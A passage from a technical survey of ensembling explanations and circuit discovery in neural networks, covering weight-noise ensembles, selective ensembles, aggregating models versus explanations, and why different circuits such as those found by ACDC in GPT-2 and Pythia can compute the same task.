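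An explanation counted as robust if it scored at least 0.8, but the procedure flagged it as uncertain if similar inputs had low scores. Neither way of combining the methods was consistently better. On an ocean dataset, 79% of explanations were robust with the rank-based ensemble and 54% with a plain average. On a white wine dataset, the figures were 8% and 57%.

The paper lists, as a desirable property, that an ensemble should be no more robust than its most robust member, and reports that its ensembles behaved this way. However, an ensemble can be more robust than all its members if they err in different directions. Suppose two methods both rank three features in the order $x$, $y$, $z$. After a small change in the input, one gives scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the other 2.2, 2.4 and 0.1. Each ranking now has a correlation of 0.5 with the original, but the average scores are 2.6, 1.7 and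 0.65, so the combined ranking is unchanged. When an ensemble's robustness falls between that of its members, their errors are probably not cancelling much.

### Noisy copies of the trained weights

NoiseGrad creates many variants of a model, without retraining it, by adding noise to the weights rather than to the input as SmoothGrad does.

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, added random noise to one layer of a trained network at a time and averaged the resulting copies. They tested whether this made explanations more similar between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On HELOC, a credit-risk dataset, they compared the networks' five highest-scoring features, counting a feature as shared only if its score had the same sign in both. Adding noise to the first layer's biases raised the average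 overlap between two networks from about 0.62 to 0.74 with only 20 noisy copies of each, and accuracy stayed about the same. Noise in later layers gave no significant improvement.

More noise could keep raising the agreement even after accuracy began to fall, so agreement alone is a poor guide to how much noise to add. The networks being compared are also different and may have had different explanations for good reason, so the smoothing may hide a real difference between them, as it may with SmoothGrad.

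The averaged explanation describes a smoothed version of the model. Suppose the model is $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1.2)$ and the input is 1. The gradient is zero because the output stays at zero until $x$ reaches 1.2. If noise changes the bias of −1.2 to −0.7 in one copy and −1.7 in another, the gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. This shows that $x$ matters nearby, but it is not the original model's gradient. It would be the exact gradient if the prediction were also the average of the copies' outputs.

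### Ensembles of separately trained models

Training several models takes more compute but shows which explanations depend on chance events in training. Identical predictions don't guarantee similar explanations. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except close to the boundary between classes.

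In experiments on German credit data, two networks trained from different random starts shared on average 27% of their top five features for the same applicant. This is not much more than the 20% shared by two different applicants under the same network.

Their selective ensembles predict the class with the most votes among the models, but abstain unless a statistical test shows that its lead is larger than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, an ensemble of five must always abstain on a two-class task, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.25%, if the classes are equally likely. When each ensemble had ten models trained from different random starts, no two ensembles made conflicting predictions on any test input. They abstained on 3–6% of inputs for most datasets, but on 29% for German credit. Averaging the models' attributions made those more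 consistent too, but the guarantee covers only predictions, and the method has no test for when to abstain from naming an important feature.

Ley and colleagues reduced the number of trained networks an ensemble needs by using mode connectivity, the finding that a path of nearly constant loss can connect two trained networks. They sampled extra networks along such paths and added noise to their weights. On HELOC, plain ensembles needed 12 trained networks before two ensembles agreed on the top five features and their signs about 40% of the time. The combined method reached the same agreement with two, although finding the path also requires training.

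Vascotto and colleagues (2025) averaged explanations from three very different kinds of model: a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. On all five of their datasets, the combined explanation was less robust than the separate explanations were on average. On the white wine data, the separate explanations had robustness scores of 70%, 67% and 93%, and the combined explanation scored 67%.

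An analyst can report only what all good models agree on, rather than average their scores. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank one feature above another only if every model with a sufficiently low error does so, and leave other pairs unranked. They prove that every ranking they report also holds in the averages used by two earlier methods.

In the motivating example, two features play symmetrical roles in the true function. Four of five networks rank the second feature above the first, and so does the average. The fifth network, which does not, has the second-lowest test error, so there is little reason to discount its ranking. A partial order leaves these two features unranked relative to each other but places both above the other two.

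The same rule could apply to several methods on one model. In the three-edge example, the only ranking that all the methods share is C above B. The average also ranks A above B, but that result depends on how large the scores are.

### Averaging models instead of explanations

An analyst with several trained models can either explain each model and average the explanations, or average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining the combined model is more accurate for some measures of importance. One of these is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without a feature and measures how much the prediction error rises.

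Suppose the correct prediction is 0 and a feature is irrelevant, so its true importance is 0. Two models trained with the feature predict 1 and −1, and two trained without it predict 2 and −2. Each model's squared error is 1 with the feature and 4 without it, so averaging the explanations gives an importance of 3. Averaging the predictions first gives 0 both with and without the feature, so the importance is correctly 0.

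More generally, for squared error and $B$ models whose predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, Paillard and colleagues find that

$$\text{error}_{\text{combined model}} = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)\text{error}_{\text{averaged explanations}}$$

plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the main error by 45%. Adding more models could never cut it by more than half, because the factor can't fall below $\rho$.

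The analysis assumes that the models' losses approach the best possible predictor's losses as the amount of data grows, and that the variance of that predictor's loss is finite. The advantage is clear only when the models improve slowly with more data, which Paillard and colleagues argue is typical of neural networks and random forests. Their derivation of the formula also drops the models' bias, a step that is valid only if the models with and without the feature have the same squared bias.

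In simulations where the true importance could be calculated, combining the models gave lower errors than averaging their explanations, both for LOCO and for a Shapley-based measure. Averaging sometimes gave less variable estimates, but a larger bias outweighed this benefit. In data from 46,382 people, the combined model used blood proteins to explain 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Two proteins linked to insulin had clear importance in the combined model, but their averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero.

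The benefit depends on the measure. It was small for measures that shuffle or resample a feature without retraining the model. There is no benefit for integrated gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so attributing the averaged model gives exactly the same scores as averaging the individual models' attributions.

An analyst with only one model has nothing to combine it with, and usually has a different purpose. Paillard and colleagues want to know which features matter in the data, so a more accurate predictor gives them better evidence. An analyst explaining a deployed model needs to show its mistakes, which a more accurate ensemble might not make. The plain-language summary of *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares the combined model to one jury that hears every witness. In that comparison, applying several attribution methods to a single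 model is like hearing the same witness give the same testimony several times.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The main objection to averaging is that the averaged scores may not describe how any one model works or match any one method's definition of importance. If one model uses only $x_1$ and another uses only $x_2$, giving each feature half the credit misdescribes both.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two inputs, averaging the integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik scores gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both sets of scores are exact under their own definitions, so averaging them does not reduce any error.

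Averaging is easier to defend when the methods estimate the same quantity. Suppose the score from method $i$ is

$$a_i = s + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $s$ is the edge's true effect, $b$ is an error that all the methods share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent error. Averaging $m$ methods divides the standard deviation of the independent errors by $\sqrt{m}$, but leaves $b$ unchanged.

Averaging scores from several methods can make a wrong selection more consistent. For example, an edge with a true effect of 0.10 doesn't belong in a circuit with a cutoff of 0.12. Suppose every method overestimates that effect by 0.05 and also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single method then keeps the edge 84% of the time, and the average of three methods keeps it 96% of the time.

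The three EAP variants are likely to share errors, because they all multiply a gradient by the same activation difference on the same prompts. At best, their average matches the effect of patching each edge, including any faults of patching. For example, backup heads compensate when GPT-2's name-mover heads are patched, which lowers the name-movers' patching scores, and averaging would not correct this. Edge pruning adjusts many edges at once, so its errors may be different. That difference and the tuning could both have helped the hybrid do better than the simple average.

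Xu and colleagues found that their ensembles worked about equally well whether they trained the models on separate data or the same data, and concluded that a lack of independence does little harm in practice. But separate training data can't remove an error that comes from the attribution methods, many of which rely on gradients.

An analyst could look for shared errors in a circuit's attribution scores by patching a random sample of edges exactly and comparing the results with each method's scores. If the methods mostly err in the same direction on the same edges, adding another similar method will improve the combined scores little. Finding the faults of patching itself would require a different test, such as holding later components fixed so that they can't compensate for the patch.

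## When different circuits compute the same thing

Several methods can find the same circuit because they share an error. Two circuits can also have few edges in common and both be correct, because the model has more than one way to produce the output.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

Suppose a model passes a signal from its input to a component $m$, which sends it on to $a$ and $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output is $y = \min(1, a + b)$. Either pathway alone gives the full output of 1.

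If ACDC first tests the edge from $a$ to the output, patching it doesn't change the output, because $b$ still supplies the 1, so ACDC removes the edge. Patching the edge from $b$ then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC tests the edge from $b$ first, it removes that edge and keeps the one from $a$.

| Circuit | Edges | Output of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Run that tests $a$ first | input → $m$, $m$ → $b$, $b$ → $y$ | 1 |
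| Run that tests $b$ first | input → $m$, $m$ → $a$, $a$ → $y$ | 1 |
| Intersection | input → $m$ | 0 |
| Union | all five | 1 |

The circuits from the two runs have a Jaccard index of 0.2, yet both work. A strict consensus would keep only the edge into $m$, leaving no path to the output. The union works, but readers can't tell from it that one pathway is enough. Reporting the circuit as "$m$, then either $a$ or $b$" would be more informative.

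Lowering the consensus level doesn't reliably help. If six of ten runs keep $a$, a level of 0.5 keeps $a$ and drops $b$. If three interchangeable pathways each appear in a third of the runs, the same level drops all three, and CIRCUS would label their edges as noise. The stability score counts each edge separately, so it can't show that one pathway is present whenever the others are missing. An analyst has to look at which edges replace each other across runs to find alternatives.

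CIRCUS doesn't make this arbitrary choice itself, because it prunes one attribution graph in which both pathways already have scores. But in the example, $a$ and $b$ would each get half of the influence on $y$, so a cutoff that would keep a single pathway with all of the influence could remove one or both of them.

### Restoring activations instead of corrupting them

The patching described so far, called noising, starts from the clean run and corrupts an activation. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores a clean activation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the two procedures detect different kinds of structure. The table shows the results of applying each procedure to $a$ alone.

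| How the output depends on $a$ and $b$ | Corrupting $a$ | Restoring $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, a + b)$ | no change | rises by 1 |
| Both are needed: $a \times b$ | falls by 1 | no change |
| They add up: $0.5a + 0.5b$ | falls by 0.5 | rises by 0.5 |

An edge that matters only when restored is a sign of redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues used this rule to sort edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. As expected, removing one edge from a redundant group had little effect on the output. The redundant edges into a component nearly always came from parts of the model that earlier research had assigned the same function.

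Using both procedures also made circuits more repeatable, though no more faithful. Across 30 random seeds, pairs of 1,000-edge IOI circuits differed in about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and about 90 fewer with edge pruning. The comparison requires noising and denoising circuits of about the same size, because if the denoising circuit is much larger, its extra additive edges will look redundant.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

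*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits that look different also work differently, using a word-copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

The task stayed the same while word frequency varied. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three prompt samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

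| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy retained by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band. The difference was statistically reliable in every model but never larger than about 0.03, so most of the disagreement also occurred between samples from the same band.

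The last column gives accuracy as a share of the full circuit's. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping only the edges found in all five conditions would lose 86% of the circuit's accuracy. Keeping the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. This suggests that ACDC usually chose the same pathways, since a majority rule would fail if ACDC had spread its choices evenly over many alternatives.

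### Testing circuits on other inputs

The main test is transfer, which takes a circuit found on one band and runs it on prompts from another. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own band and 86–95% on the others.

The averages don't show that circuits in Pythia-1.4B transferred better in one direction than the other. Circuits from the two more frequent bands scored 72% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits scored 80% and 86%. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on the frequent bands, matching the frequent bands' own circuits. The paper attributes this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for frequent words. The circuits for frequent words may therefore lack some edges that help with rare words, even if both kinds use the same basic mechanism.

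A second transfer test starts with the edges common to all conditions and adds a band's "specific" edges. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on the same band and 0.73 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, for Pythia-70M. The paper defines specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the gain of 0.76 closes the whole gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test probably added all of a band's edges outside the common set. Many of those edges also appear in other bands' circuits, which would make the high ratios less surprising.

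The researchers also ran interchange interventions, which don't depend on ACDC. They took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and crossing bands made almost no difference. But the best layer was always late in the network, where the inserted activation may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in a compatible way across bands, but is weaker evidence of how the model found it.

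### A control with two real mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the test could never fail, so the researchers trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in layers after the first impaired copying but not recall, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers impaired recall but not copying. This showed, without circuit discovery, that the two rules relied on different components.

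The researchers then ran the same ACDC procedure on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and adding one rule's specific edges did not help on the other rule. The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in a small model built to have them, but it may still miss subtler cases in a pretrained language model.

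Transfer was also high in a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with ratios of 94–99%. The edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while the strict intersection did much worse.

### The threshold check

ACDC's threshold could have produced these results, because a loose enough setting would put every useful edge in every circuit. The researchers chose one threshold per model using the control condition, then tried the next looser and tighter settings on the same condition. Circuit sizes varied by a factor of about 2 to 3 across the three settings. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the circuits had 3,770, 2,097 and 1,197 edges.

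Transfer, which the researchers measured as accuracy on the four bands divided by accuracy on the control condition, changed much less. The looser setting changed it by at most 2.2 percentage points and the tighter setting by at most 5.5. The high transfer was therefore not specific to one threshold, although the ratio can stay the same when accuracy falls by the same proportion on the bands and the control. The check also doesn't show which of the three circuits is the best explanation.

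### Keeping a component's other outputs

After the analyst has selected a circuit's edges, the circuit's accuracy also depends on the evaluation method. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges clean and corrupts the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every output clean for any component with at least one selected edge.

Suppose a head sends its output to 200 later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation gives the clean signal to that one component, while source-level evaluation gives it to all 200. Source-level evaluation therefore measures the circuit's performance with 199 extra edges that the circuit doesn't contain.

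The effect was largest for the strict intersection in Pythia-1.4B. Its accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M the difference was 22 points. A researcher using source-level evaluation could conclude that the strict consensus was nearly complete, even though most of the measured accuracy depended on edges it had dropped. Parekh's patching test of consensus nodes has a similar weakness.

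### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits with little overlap. They used a method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Excluded edges carried zeros instead of corrupted activations.

Two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the correct name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.04. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. The circuits' nodes had a Jaccard index of 0.64, but random sets of nodes of the same sizes would have about 0.54, because each circuit used around 70% of all nodes.

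Perfect accuracy here requires only that the circuit give the correct name a higher probability than the other name, not that it reproduce the model's probabilities. A stricter requirement ruled out many of the alternative circuits in a related test with edge pruning. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.06 when the search aimed only for the correct name, and the lowest index was 0.34 when it aimed to match the model's full output distribution.

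The two circuits also don't behave like the redundant pathways in the earlier example. Removing the smaller circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, although 1,193 of the larger circuit's edges remained. An independent pathway should have kept working. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model may disrupt one circuit once the other is removed. The search method also tends to select circuits whose removal breaks the task. The experiment shows that very different sets of edges can perform IOI alone, but not that the full model uses each of them independently.

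Twenty repeated searches produced IOI circuits that averaged 929 edges but had only 11 in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but they also report that an 11-edge intersection still chose the correct name more than 90% of the time. The edges common to every circuit can therefore be enough to perform a simple version of a task, even when they make up a small fraction of each circuit.

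They reduced this intersection to a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. The chain alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge was essential. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. This drop is hard to explain because removing one edge already breaks the chain.

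### The order of attention heads

The clearest example of an arbitrary choice is the order in which ACDC tests attention heads. The heads within a layer work in parallel, so their numbering has no meaning, but ACDC tests them in numerical order by default. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only this order and kept the threshold at 0.00398.

The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. With zeros in place of corrupted activations, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 appeared in every run. Sampling noise can't account for this variation, since only the order of the heads changed, and collecting more prompts wouldn't necessarily remove it.

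### Why the data may not single out one circuit

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small networks on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Because the researchers checked every candidate, a faulty search can't explain why they found more than one explanation.

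Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a counting argument for larger models. If we ignore tiny differences in output, circuits can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results on a set of prompts. When there are more possible circuits than results, at least two circuits must give nearly the same result. With enough circuits per result, at least one such pair must also have little overlap.

The argument is less decisive for realistic datasets, because the number of distinguishable results multiplies with every prompt. The proof counts one edge per attention head or MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about $10^{47}$ possible circuits. With 50 prompts and ten distinguishable outputs for each, there are $10^{50}$ possible results, so no two circuits have to produce the same one. Two circuits could also agree with each other but not with the full model, which the proof rules out by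 assumption. The experiments are therefore better evidence of non-unique circuits than the theorem.

### Telling the causes apart

An analyst should first check whether the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one, since a tighter threshold alone can produce that pattern. If each circuit has edges that the other lacks, the analyst has three main explanations to test.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
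|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Keep the settings and search order fixed, and use more prompts or exact patching | The circuits become more similar |
| Arbitrary choice among equivalent circuits | Keep the prompts and settings fixed, and change only the search order or random seed | The edges change, but each circuit still matches the model |
| Different mechanisms | Run each condition's circuit on the other condition, with edge-level evaluation | Each circuit works on its own condition and fails on the other |

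These explanations can overlap, because sampling noise may determine which of two almost equally strong pathways is selected. More prompts will settle the choice if one pathway is slightly stronger, but not if the two are equally strong.

Equivalent circuits also don't prove that the model has several working pathways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its results leave this open. A researcher can test it by removing each pathway from the full model separately and then removing both together. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the output stays at 1 after either removal and falls to 0 after both.

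Transfer has to be tested in both directions. In Wu and colleagues' example, the "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, but the "senators" circuit failed on the "teachers" prompt. This suggests that it lacks something needed for the "teachers" prompt, not that the two prompts use entirely separate mechanisms.

Even testing transfer in both directions can miss a difference between two mechanisms if they give the same answer. A model could complete "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is" by copying from the prompt or by recalling the fact, and a circuit for either mechanism would pass the test. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the first sentence would distinguish the two mechanisms, because copying would then give "Lyon" and recall would still give "Paris".
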